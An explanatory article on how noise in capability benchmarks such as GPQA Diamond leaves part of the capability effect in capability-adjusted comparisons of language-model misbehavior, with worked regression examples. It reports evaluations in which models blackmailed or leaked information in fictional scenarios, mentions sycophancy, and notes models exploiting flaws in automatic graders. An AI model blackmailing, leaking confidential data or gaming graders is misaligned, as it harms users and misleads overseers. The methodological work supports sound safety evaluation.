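# Measurement error in capability benchmarks and its effect on capability-adjusted comparisons of misbehavior in language models

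## What does it mean to compare misbehavior at equal capability?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A misbehavior test places the model in situations where it could do something its developer or user does not want, such as leaking a confidential document or helping with a crime, and the misbehavior rate is the share of cases in which it does. Benchmark scores and misbehavior rates are often correlated across models. Researchers who want to know whether one developer's models behave better than another's, rather than just being more or less capable, therefore have reason to adjust misbehavior rates for capability. They usually do this with benchmark scores, which measure capability with error, and that error carries over into the adjusted comparison. Epidemiologists and psychologists faced the same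 problem with their own measures well before anyone tested language models for misbehavior.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. The two models also differ a good deal in ability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the provider-reported scores are 44.0 for Mistral-Large and 77.2 for o3-mini.

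The 84-percentage-point gap between them could reflect ability as well as disposition, meaning the tendency to do the unwanted thing when able to do it. Ability can raise or lower misbehavior rates. AgentHarm, a test that sets models harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of each task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the one with the best AgentHarm safety score was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest GPQA score. The safety score alone doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

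Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned small models on quizzes with one-character or one-word answers, and some of the models then gave equally short answers to harmful requests. Llama Guard, Meta's automatic classifier of harmful content, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, which made a lack of capability look like a lack of safety.

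### Adjusting for capability

Statisticians call capability a confounder here. A confounder is a third variable that is associated with the property being compared (here the developer) and also influences the outcome (here the misbehavior rate), so it can produce a difference between groups even when the property itself has no effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give a textbook example: more people die in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both swimming and ice cream sales. Whether to adjust for capability depends on the question, as *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* notes of confounders in general. A company about to deploy a model needs its raw misbehavior rate, but the question here is how misbehavior rates differ between developers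 at equal capability.

A control variable is a measured quantity that the analyst holds constant to remove a confounder's influence. The most direct way to do this is to compare only models with the same value. Wang and colleagues built a capability composite from GPQA and MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge). They expressed each score in standard deviations from the average of the panel, the set of models being compared, and took the mean of the two. Three models from different developers scored about 0.8 on this composite, but their rates of blackmail or leaking were 1% for o3-mini, 30% for Grok-4.3 and 81% for DeepSeek-V3. Differences this large among models of similar measured capability may reflect differences in disposition.

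Close matches are scarce, though, and Mistral-Large is no match for o3-mini. Regression gets around this by estimating how the misbehavior rate changes with capability across the whole panel and then subtracting the part of the gap that capability accounts for. The model behind it is

Y = constant + γG + βC + noise

where Y is a model's misbehavior rate, C is its capability, and G is 1 for models in one group and 0 for models in the other. A group can be a developer, or any other property under comparison, such as the use of reasoning training. The capability slope β is the change in the misbehavior rate per unit of capability. The true adjusted gap γ is what the analyst is after: the difference in misbehavior rate between the groups at equal capability. Averaging the equation within each group and subtracting gives

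raw gap = γ + βΔ

with Δ, the capability gap, standing for the difference in mean capability between the groups.

For the opening pair, γ depends heavily on β. Let G be 1 for Mistral-Large and 0 for o3-mini, and suppose that GPQA scores measure capability exactly and that there is no noise. The raw gap is then 84 percentage points and Δ is −33.2. If each extra GPQA point lowered the misbehavior rate by 1 percentage point, capability would account for 33 of the 84 points and γ would be about 51. If each lowered it by 2.5 percentage points, capability would account for 83 and γ would be about 1. If each instead raised it by 0.3 percentage points, γ would be about 94, which is larger than the raw gap.

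Two models give one equation with two unknowns, so the analyst needs a panel in which models of the same group differ in capability. For blackmail and leaking, even the sign of the slope is unsettled. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.44 between the composite and safe behavior, meaning that the more capable models tended to misbehave more, though o3-mini was a conspicuous exception. When they extended the panel to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. The uncertainty interval included zero both times.

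The equation also assumes that misbehavior changes linearly with capability, with the same slope in both groups. Misbehavior rates must stay between 0% and 100%, so a straight line can only approximate them, and it does so poorly for a model at 1%. The slopes may also differ between groups. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation between capability and safe behavior of +0.59 among eight OpenAI models and −1.00 among four Mistral models, though correlations from so few models are fragile. If the slopes do differ, there is no single gap at equal capability, because the gap changes with the level of capability.

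A regression residual is the difference between an observed value and the value that the fitted line predicts. If the line predicts a misbehavior rate of 40% at a certain benchmark score, and a model with that score misbehaves in 55% of cases, its residual is +15 percentage points. A partial correlation is the correlation between two sets of residuals, which the analyst gets by regressing each of two variables on a control variable. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and pool deaths correlated at 0.49. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the partial correlation was −0.02.

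Wang and colleagues apply the same procedure to ranks, using each model's position in the ordering instead of its raw score. After adjusting for their composite, they still found a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models between safety on AgentHarm and safety on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they posed with jailbreak prompts. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree, and the partial correlation indicates that they agree more than this composite predicts.

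For a comparison of groups, the variable of interest is the group label G. Regressing Y and G separately on the control variable, and then the residuals of Y on those of G, gives exactly the coefficient on G that a joint regression would give. If the groups differ in capability, fitting one line through all the models regardless of group and comparing the groups' average residuals understates the gap, because the line has already absorbed part of the group difference as if it were an effect of capability.

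### The score in place of the ability

Everything so far has treated C as known. Nobody observes it. The analyst has a benchmark score, W, and

W = C + U

where U is the error: whatever moves the score other than the model's true general ability. The three matched models above give a hint of the problem. On the composite, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are about level. On provider-reported GPQA scores they are 18 points apart, 77.2 against 59.1. Part of the discrepancy comes from the inclusion of MMLU in the composite, and part may come from Wang and colleagues having rerun GPQA under a protocol of their own. But if capability is a single quantity, the two measures cannot both be right about the distance between these models, and a match on one is a mismatch on the other.

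Reliability, λ, is the usual summary of how much error a score contains. It is the share of the variance in the score that comes from true capability:

λ = variance of C / variance of W

Reliability ranges from 0, when the score is all noise, to 1, when it has no random error. It depends on the panel of models as well as the benchmark. Suppose true capability has a variance of 80 across a panel and random error adds 20. Reliability is then 80/100, or 0.8. Now suppose the panel consists of two developers' models, and the difference between the developers' averages accounts for 60 of those 80 units. Within each developer, only 20 units of true variance remain, against the same 20 units of error, so reliability is 0.5. This within-group reliability is the one that matters for comparing groups, because once the regression includes G, the slope is estimated entirely from differences among models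 in the same group.

Reliability describes the amount of error, but the kind of error also matters. Classical error is random, meaning that it averages zero and is unrelated to the model's capability, group or misbehavior rate. Error from the chance selection of test questions is close to classical, as is error from the randomness in a model's sampled answers.

Systematic error depends on a model's group, its capability, or its misbehavior. The error depends on the group if test questions leaked into one developer's training data, and on capability if strong models all score just below the maximum. It depends on misbehavior if a model that habitually exploits flaws in automatic graders earns benchmark points through the same behavior that a misbehavior test counts against it.

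If every model scores five points too high, the constant in the regression absorbs the error and the estimated gap in misbehavior does not change. A high reliability estimate does not rule out systematic error. Analysts often estimate reliability from the consistency of a score across repeated runs or across two halves of a test, and a model that has memorized the answers will score very consistently.

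### Where the control variable comes from

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual way to compute W in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks let developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Winogrande (commonsense questions). They standardized the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

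Then they took the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. With 12 unrelated benchmarks and a large panel of models, the figure would be about 8%, so these benchmarks have a lot in common. Each model's position along the component is its capabilities score. Scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

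The last step was to compute the rank correlation across models between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher means safer. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of conversations that other language models grade for how well they would please people. It was −66.8% for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, which means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

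Ren and colleagues note, for comparison, that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A fairer comparison uses each of the 12 benchmarks' correlation with the capabilities score, which ranges from 61.5% to 89.7%. ETHICS and MT-Bench fall well inside that range, so ETHICS orders models much as a capability benchmark would.

These are associations, and the method does not produce adjusted misbehavior scores. The figure of −66.8% gives no slope in percentage points and no residual for any one model, so it cannot show which of two developers has the more sycophantic models at equal capability. It also doesn't account for who developed each model. If one developer made both the most capable and the most sycophantic models in the panel, the correlation would mix that developer's γ with the general β. Ren and colleagues ask that new safety benchmarks report their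 capabilities correlation, and they prefer benchmarks designed to keep capability out. They do not recommend statistical adjustment, and they doubt that norms such as controlling for capability hold up once a benchmark becomes popular.

Adjustment uses a capabilities score of this sort as W in the regression or the partial correlation. Wang and colleagues do this with their two-benchmark composite, and they note that every adjusted result is conditional on it, since MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge but not tool use or planning. They also warn that error in these scores can weaken a partial correlation. Error can also strengthen one, which is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the leftover difference as disposition. When Westfall and Yarkoni replaced the recorded temperature in their simulation with people's ratings of how hot the day felt, at a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation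 between ice cream and drowning was 0.33 instead of zero, a remainder called residual confounding.

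## Why does a noisy benchmark remove only part of the capability effect?

When an analyst compares two developers' models and controls for a benchmark score, part of the capability effect stays in the estimated gap in misbehavior, as in the ice cream and drowning example. If the benchmark's errors are classical, a few lines of algebra show how large that part is. Leaked test questions and other systematic errors violate this assumption and can have quite different effects.

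### A flatter slope

In a panel of models from a single group, capability is the only thing to adjust for. The models' misbehavior rates scatter around a line of slope β when plotted against true capability, but the analyst has to plot them against the benchmark score. Error in the score moves a model's point to the right if the score is too high and to the left if it is too low. It doesn't change the point's height, because it doesn't affect how the model behaves. The cloud of points therefore gets wider but no taller, and the line fitted through it is shallower. Ting (2026) explains the effect this way in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, written for astronomers, who encounter it when they estimate the properties of stars from noisy spectra.

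For the exact amount, start from the least-squares slope, which is the covariance of the two variables (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the explanatory one:

b = covariance of W and Y / variance of W

Now replace W with C + U. The error U doesn't vary with Y, so it adds nothing to the numerator, which remains β times the variance of C. It does add to the denominator, because the variance of W is the variance of C plus the variance of U. Therefore

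b = β × variance of C / (variance of C + variance of U) = λβ

The estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability, an effect called regression dilution. If capability has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.8, and a true slope of 10 percentage points per unit of capability is estimated as 8.

How much the slope shrinks depends only on the size of the error relative to the spread in true values. In Ting's three examples, the slope shrinks by 1% when the typical error is a tenth of the typical spread, by 10% when it is a third, and by half when the two are equal. The number of data points does not appear in the formula, so a larger panel will not reduce the shrinkage.

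Measuring misbehavior more precisely doesn't correct the diluted slope. A misbehavior rate from 100 test cases is imprecise, but the errors move the points up and down rather than sideways, and they cancel on average. Doubling the number of misbehavior tests gives a more precise estimate of the same diluted slope. Fitting a more flexible curve doesn't correct it either. Ting trained a small neural network on noisy inputs from a straight-line relationship. When the errors were as large as the spread of the true inputs, the network's predictions rose only about half as steeply as the true values, as did those of an ordinary regression.

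### Adjusted scores still rise with capability

Suppose the analyst uses the diluted slope to give every model a capability-adjusted misbehavior score, the residual Y − bW. Substituting for Y, b and W gives

Y − bW = constant + βC − λβ(C + U) + noise = constant + β(1 − λ)C − λβU + noise

After the adjustment, the score still depends on C, with a slope of β(1 − λ), which is 2 percentage points per unit of capability in the example. If two models have identical dispositions but differ by two units of capability, the more capable one will look 4 percentage points worse, on average, in the adjusted scores.

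The other new term, −λβU, carries the benchmark's random error into the adjusted misbehavior score. If a model scores half a unit too high on the benchmark by chance, its adjusted misbehavior score is 4 points too low, because the line predicts more misbehavior at higher benchmark scores. If β were negative, the same error would make the model look worse instead.

Least squares makes the adjusted scores uncorrelated with the benchmark W, whatever its reliability, so confirming that they are uncorrelated doesn't test whether the adjustment removed the effect of capability. Testing that would require their correlation with true capability C, which nobody can compute.

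### The leak into a group comparison

For two groups, the analyst regresses Y on G and W together, and the λ in b = λβ becomes the within-group reliability. The estimated gap is the raw gap minus b times the difference between the groups' mean scores. Classical errors average zero in both groups, so the difference in mean scores equals Δ, apart from chance. The benchmark gets the distance between the groups right and the slope wrong, and the product of the two is too small:

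estimated gap = (γ + βΔ) − λβΔ = γ + β(1 − λ)Δ

The last term, β(1 − λ)Δ, is the part of the capability effect that remains in the estimated gap. If γ is zero, the estimated gap consists entirely of this term.

Lord (1958), in *Large-Sample Covariance Analysis When the Control Variable Is Fallible*, pointed out that the usual adjustment does not fully account for initial differences between groups when the control variable contains errors.

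In a numerical example, two developers have equally many models in the panel, and the second developer's models are 1.5 units more capable on average. Capability has a variance of 1 across the whole panel, and the benchmark's error variance is 0.25. Each unit of capability adds 10 percentage points of misbehavior. The developers' models have the same disposition, so γ = 0. The raw gap in misbehavior is therefore 15 points, all due to capability, and a perfect adjustment would reduce it to zero.

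Across the whole panel the reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.80. An analyst who puts that figure into the formula expects 10 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 3 points to remain. But much of the panel's variance lies between the developers. With two equal groups, the difference in means contributes Δ²/4 to the variance, here 0.5625, which leaves 0.4375 within each developer. The error variance is still 0.25. Within-group reliability is therefore 0.4375/0.6875, or 0.64, and the regression reports a gap of

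10 × 0.36 × 1.5 ≈ 5.5 percentage points

More than a third of the raw gap survives the adjustment, and an unwary reader would put it down to disposition.

Jerzak and Jessee (2026) state in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* that when a regression includes other variables, the dilution factor uses only the variance in the true predictor that those variables leave unexplained. The factor is never higher than the ordinary reliability, and the two are equal only when the true predictor is uncorrelated with the other variables. Here the other variable is the developer, so whenever developers differ in capability, the pooled reliability understates how much of the capability effect remains after adjustment.

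This problem gets worse as the capability gap between the groups grows. The following table varies only that gap and keeps everything else in the example fixed, including the pooled reliability of 0.80.

| Capability gap Δ | Within-group reliability | Raw gap (points) | False gap after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 15 | 5.5 |
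| 1.8 | 0.43 | 18 | 10.2 |

The adjustment removes about four fifths of the capability effect in the first row but less than half in the last, even though the benchmark is the same in every row. So adjustment works worst when comparing a developer of frontier models with a developer of small ones, which is where the analyst needs it most.

The leak is smaller when the panel is unbalanced. If one developer supplied only a tenth of the models, a gap of 1.5 units would account for less of the total variance, within-group reliability would be 0.76, and the leak would be 3.6 points. In simulations for *Using Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA) With Fallible Covariates* (2011), Culpepper and Aguinis likewise found that ordinary regression was most biased when the two groups were of equal size. They also derived an exact formula for the false group effect as a share of the variance in the outcome. The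 formula uses the pooled reliability and allows for group differences in its denominator. For the two-developer example, it gives the same 5.5 points.

Fitting one line through all the models and then comparing the developers' average residuals gives a gap of only 3 points in the example. This method looks better here only because γ is zero, so the single line has no real difference to absorb. If γ were 10, the method would give 8.5 points (5.5 from the real difference and 3 from the leak), while the joint regression would give 15.5. A fair comparison of the leaks must therefore also consider how much of γ each method keeps.

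Composites such as those of Ren, Wang and their colleagues express scores in standard deviations, which changes how much measurement error shrinks the slope. Jerzak and Jessee show that with a standardized score, a simple regression slope is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.80 turns a slope of 10 into 8.9 rather than 8. But standardizing also reduces the distance between the groups from 1.5 units to 1.34, so the adjusted gap, including the part of the capability effect left in it, is exactly the same as with unstandardized scores.

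### Matched models

Matching models on benchmark score has the same problem, even though it needs no slope. If the developers in the example have mean capabilities of −0.75 and +0.75, we could match one model from each that scores 0. The stronger developer's model scored below its developer's average, probably in part because of bad luck on the benchmark, while the other model scored above its developer's average, probably with some good luck. The best estimate of a model's true capability is its developer's mean plus λ times the difference between its score and that mean, where λ is the within-group reliability. This gives +0.27 for the stronger developer's model and −0.27 for the other.

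So two models with the same score differ by (1 − λ)Δ = 0.55 units in expected capability. At 10 points per unit, their expected misbehavior differs by 5.5 points. Matching leaves the same amount of the capability effect as regression does, for the same reason. Kahneman (1965) warned that matching people on correlated measures of low reliability is very likely to produce spurious effects. Three models from three developers that all score about 0.8 on a composite therefore may not be equally capable, and on average the one from the strongest developer will be the most capable.

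### Two safety tests and one noisy control

A partial correlation between two safety measures, like the one that Wang and colleagues computed for AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, has the same problem.

Suppose each of two safety measures correlates 0.7 with true capability and they have nothing else in common. They then correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, and controlling for true capability would bring this to zero. A benchmark with reliability λ correlates with each measure at only 0.7√λ. If r is the correlation of each measure with capability, the partial correlation given the benchmark is

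r²(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

At a reliability of 0.7, the correlation left after adjustment is 0.147/0.657, or about 0.22. It is 0.09 at a reliability of 0.9, 0.32 at 0.5, and the full 0.49 at zero. The formula also roughly reproduces the ice cream result. If sales and drownings are equally correlated with temperature, the formula gives 0.37 for a raw correlation of 0.49 and a reliability of 0.40. Westfall and Yarkoni found 0.33 in one simulated summer.

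Readers can easily mistake a partial correlation of 0.22 for evidence of a modest shared disposition, because it has the expected sign and a plausible size, and would be statistically significant in a large enough panel.

### Why more models make the false finding more certain

The result from one simulated summer could be due to chance, so Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the same settings. After controlling for the ratings, they found a spurious link between ice cream and drowning in 92% of the runs. A test at the usual 5% significance level should find one in only 5%.

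They also calculated the false-positive rate for settings typical of several sciences. In each row of the next table, the predictor has no effect of its own. The listed correlation is the one between the predictor and the control variable, and the control variable has the same correlation with the outcome. The listed reliability applies to both the predictor and the control.

| Sample size | Correlations | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
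|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The false-positive rate mostly rises down the table, even though the correlations get weaker, which should make confounding less of a problem. It rises because the samples grow faster than the effects shrink. Even a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, gives five times the nominal false-positive rate in the bottom row.

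At a sample size of 120 and a reliability of 0.4, the table gives a rate of 20%, compared with 92% in the ice cream simulation. The table's rate is lower mainly because its correlations are weaker and its predictor is also noisy, which hides the false effect along with any true one. A developer's name, however, is a predictor without such noise. With a noise-free predictor and the same correlations of 0.5, the rate would be roughly 44%, so the table understates the rate for comparisons of developers.

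Larger samples usually make findings more reliable, but here they make false positives more common because they reduce random error without removing the bias from the noisy benchmark. As the panel grows, the estimated gap converges on γ + β(1 − λ)Δ rather than on γ. A significance test checks only whether the estimate differs from zero by more than chance would allow. If γ is zero but the remaining capability effect, β(1 − λ)Δ, is not, a large enough panel will therefore produce a significant result.

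In the two-developer example, suppose models also vary for reasons unrelated to capability or developer, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around the adjusted gap extends about 14 points either way, and about one panel in eight yields a statistically significant false gap. With 100 models, nearly half do, and with 400, 96% do. The average estimated gap is 5.5 points at all three sample sizes.

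Panels of language models are usually small, like the 21 and 40 models of Wang and colleagues. With so few models, the adjusted gap will probably not be significant. This doesn't show that the adjustment worked, though an analyst might think so. The interval is wide enough to include zero, but its center is still off by the same 5.5 points. If several small studies used similar benchmarks and developers, each might find no significant gap, but a meta-analysis that pooled them would find the false gap.

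Reporting estimates instead of significance tests doesn't avoid the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni describe a case with a true partial correlation of 0.01, a sample of 100, reliabilities of 0.4 and strong confounding. The average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of the estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value.

They also found that false positives were most frequent at moderate reliability and fell back to 5% as reliability approached zero. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to the decision to give the predictor and the control the same reliability. When both are close to pure noise, the predictor cannot correlate with anything, so the false effect disappears. Zoh and colleagues showed that with an exact predictor, the spurious partial correlation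 always grows as the control gets worse. Developer comparisons have an exact predictor, so a noisier benchmark always leaves more of the capability effect in the comparison.

### Which way the leak points

So far the leak has created a gap where there was none, but it can also hide a real one. The leak has the same sign as βΔ, the part of the raw gap that capability explains. When βΔ has the same sign as the real difference γ, the adjusted gap is too large. When the signs differ, the leak offsets the real difference. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports the same pattern in epidemiological simulations, where error in a confounder biased the estimated effect away from zero or toward it, depending on the signs of the relationships.

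The leak can even reverse the ranking of two developers. Suppose the second developer's models misbehave 4 points more at equal capability but are 1.5 units more capable, and that capability now lowers misbehavior by 10 points per unit. The raw gap is 4 − 15 = −11. Adjustment leaves 5.5 of those 15 points in the comparison, so the adjusted gap is 4 − 5.5 = −1.5. The second developer still looks slightly better, although its models are worse at equal capability. For blackmail and leaking, the sign of the capability slope is uncertain, so we can't know in advance which developer the leak favors.

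Under classical error, λ lies between 0 and 1, so apart from chance, the adjusted gap lies between the raw gap and the true one. If controlling for a benchmark reduces a gap from 15 points to 5.5, the true gap is below 5.5, and possibly zero or negative. Adjusting for a noisy benchmark therefore gives a less biased estimate than not adjusting. This may not hold if the benchmark has systematic errors.

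### When nothing leaks

The leak is a product of three factors, β, 1 − λ and Δ, and it vanishes if any of them is zero.

If β = 0, capability has no effect on the misbehavior in question, so there is nothing to adjust for. If Δ = 0, the groups are equally capable on average. Measurement error still dilutes the slope, but the analyst multiplies that slope by zero. Culpepper and Aguinis note that this is why the problem arises in nonexperimental comparisons. Random assignment makes groups equal on average, but language models are not randomly assigned to developers. If λ = 1, the benchmark measures capability exactly, and the adjustment removes the whole effect. Westfall and Yarkoni likewise find that the false-positive rate stays at its nominal 5% when the control variable contains no error or is unrelated to either the outcome or the predictor.

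The data give some information about the first two factors. The diluted slope b is zero only if β is zero or the benchmark has zero reliability, and the difference in mean scores estimates Δ without bias, though both estimates are rough in a small panel. A table with one score per model doesn't show how much of the spread is error, so reliability has to be estimated from the benchmark's number of questions and how much a model's score changes when someone reruns the test.

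## How much random error do capability benchmarks contain, and what does saturation do to it?

The number of questions in a benchmark is enough for a first estimate of its random error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the designers could have used. A model's true score is the share of the whole pool that it would get right. Its observed score differs from that because the draw may happen to suit it or not. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the typical size of this chance deviation, the standard error, follows the binomial formula:

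standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 hardest questions in GPQA. At 60% accuracy, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/198), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Analysts often have to work this out for themselves. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed, only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

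The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but on some tests they aren't. Reading tests have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, one such test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 from the formula.

### Errors that all models share

For comparisons between models, the binomial formula can also be too pessimistic. If the 198 questions happen to be easy, every model's score goes up, and a shared error of this kind does no harm to the adjustment. Only the part that differs from model to model dilutes the slope. For two models A and B that answer the same questions, the variance of the error in their difference is

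variance of A's error + variance of B's error − 2 × covariance of the two errors

The covariance between two models' scores is large when both tend to get the same questions wrong, as models of similar ability usually do. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked this on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two similar scores was about equal to the binomial standard error of one score. It would be √2 times as large if each model answered a separate set of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models that both score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points with shared questions and 6 with separate ones.

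This rule of thumb gives a rough figure for the error that matters in the regression adjustment. The variance of the difference is the sum of the variance specific to A and the variance specific to B. If that sum equals one binomial variance, each model's share is about half of it. At 60% on GPQA Diamond, the relevant error is then 3.5/√2, or about 2.5 points. But the rule comes from pairs with similar scores. Which questions are hard differs more between a strong model and a weak one, so less of the error cancels in a panel of models with mixed ability.

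### Reruns and rewordings

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran three models ten times in each combination of two software frameworks and two temperature settings. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that an analyst needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

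The binomial standard error of a single run already includes variation between runs, so the two should not be added together. One of the models, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in one framework, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The binomial standard error at that accuracy on 500 tasks is 2.2 points. Variation between runs therefore accounts for about a quarter of the error variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. Averaging over many runs removes only that quarter. Epoch AI, a research group that does its own benchmark testing, runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times, and its standard errors are still 2 to 3 points.

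Averaging scores over repeated runs improves a comparison between models more than it improves a single model's score. When models answer the same questions, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels, but the error from rerunning does not, because that error is independent for each model. Sida Wang found that rerun noise is typically the larger part of the error that remains in a comparison. On HumanEval, averaging over reruns cuts the standard error of a difference between models from 4 points to 1 or 2. Running the capability benchmark more times therefore gives an analyst a noticeably better control variable without new questions.

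Prompt wording is another source of error. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, stray characters or personas, or by paraphrasing. Within one kind of alteration, the gap between a model's best and worst score averaged 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

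These figures overstate the error in an ordinary benchmark score, because they are differences between extremes and some of the prompts were deliberately damaged. Paraphrasing is closer to the choice a test designer faces. It changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but changed GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Romanou and colleagues also report that alterations can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. That variance is among one model's right and wrong answers and includes rerun noise, so the result doesn't mean that half of the variance between models is error.

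If all models get the same wording, it distorts comparisons only if it affects their scores differently. Those differences aren't entirely random, since the small Llama lost far more points than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The testing software can also cause systematic errors in particular models' scores. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a limit on answer length at first voided 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 answers on GPQA Diamond.

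Some benchmarks use another language model to grade free-form answers, and the choice of grader and instructions adds error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors ignoring these choices were 53% to 70% too small. His examples were safety and political ideology, so the figure for a capability benchmark may well differ.

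### From a standard error to a reliability

A standard error becomes a reliability once the analyst knows how widely true scores vary across the panel:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + standard error²)

The next table applies this to a 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond. The true standard deviations are illustrative. The last column assumes that half of the error variance is common to all models, following Sida Wang's rule of thumb.

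| Accuracy | Standard error (points) | True standard deviation (points) | Reliability, full binomial error | Reliability, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 96% | 1.4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

If these are within-group reliabilities, the adjustment in the first row leaves 6% of the capability effect in the comparison, or 3% with the smaller error. In the last row, it leaves 66%, or 49% with the smaller error.

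Epoch AI published its own GPQA Diamond scores for one leading model from each of eight developers. The scores range from 51.3% for Mistral Large to 87.0% for Grok 4, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points and a typical standard error of 2.7 points. Random error therefore accounts for about 5% of the observed variance, which gives a reliability of about 0.95.

The developers' reported scores provide a second set of results for the same eight models. The differences between the two sets have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.99. The true reliability is probably between this figure and the lower estimate, which is too low because it counts error that all eight models share. The 0.99 is too high because both sets of scores come from the same questions, so a model that happens to know those topics benefits in both. With either figure, GPQA Diamond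 separates these eight models very well, at least in the kind of ability it tests.

The top three models alone are GPT-5 (84.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.8%) and Grok 4 (87.0%). Their scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the typical standard error is 2.3. Error alone would be expected to produce a wider spread than that, so subtracting the error variance from the observed variance gives a negative estimate of the true variance. The three models may well differ in ability, but we can't tell from these scores. The questions and testing procedure are the same as before, so the result changed only because the panel did.

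Psychologists call this restriction of range. Reliability depends on both the benchmark and the panel of models tested, so an analyst cannot look up a single figure for GPQA Diamond. *Signal and Noise* (2025) rates 30 benchmarks by how well they separate better models from worse ones, relative to the random variation between training steps. Those ratings also depend on the panel, which contains 375 models ranging from 60 million to 32 billion parameters. A benchmark that easily separates these models may not distinguish one frontier model from another.

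Analysts often narrow the panel on purpose, for example by keeping only each developer's latest flagship model to make the comparison fair. This can help because it tends to shrink the capability gap Δ between the groups. But it also lowers the benchmark's reliability, so adjusting for the benchmark score removes a smaller share of the remaining gap. With only one flagship per developer, the regression cannot estimate the slope.

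### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

These standard errors don't account for mistakes in the benchmark itself. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI maintains, is a set of several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Scores rose across the board, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts.

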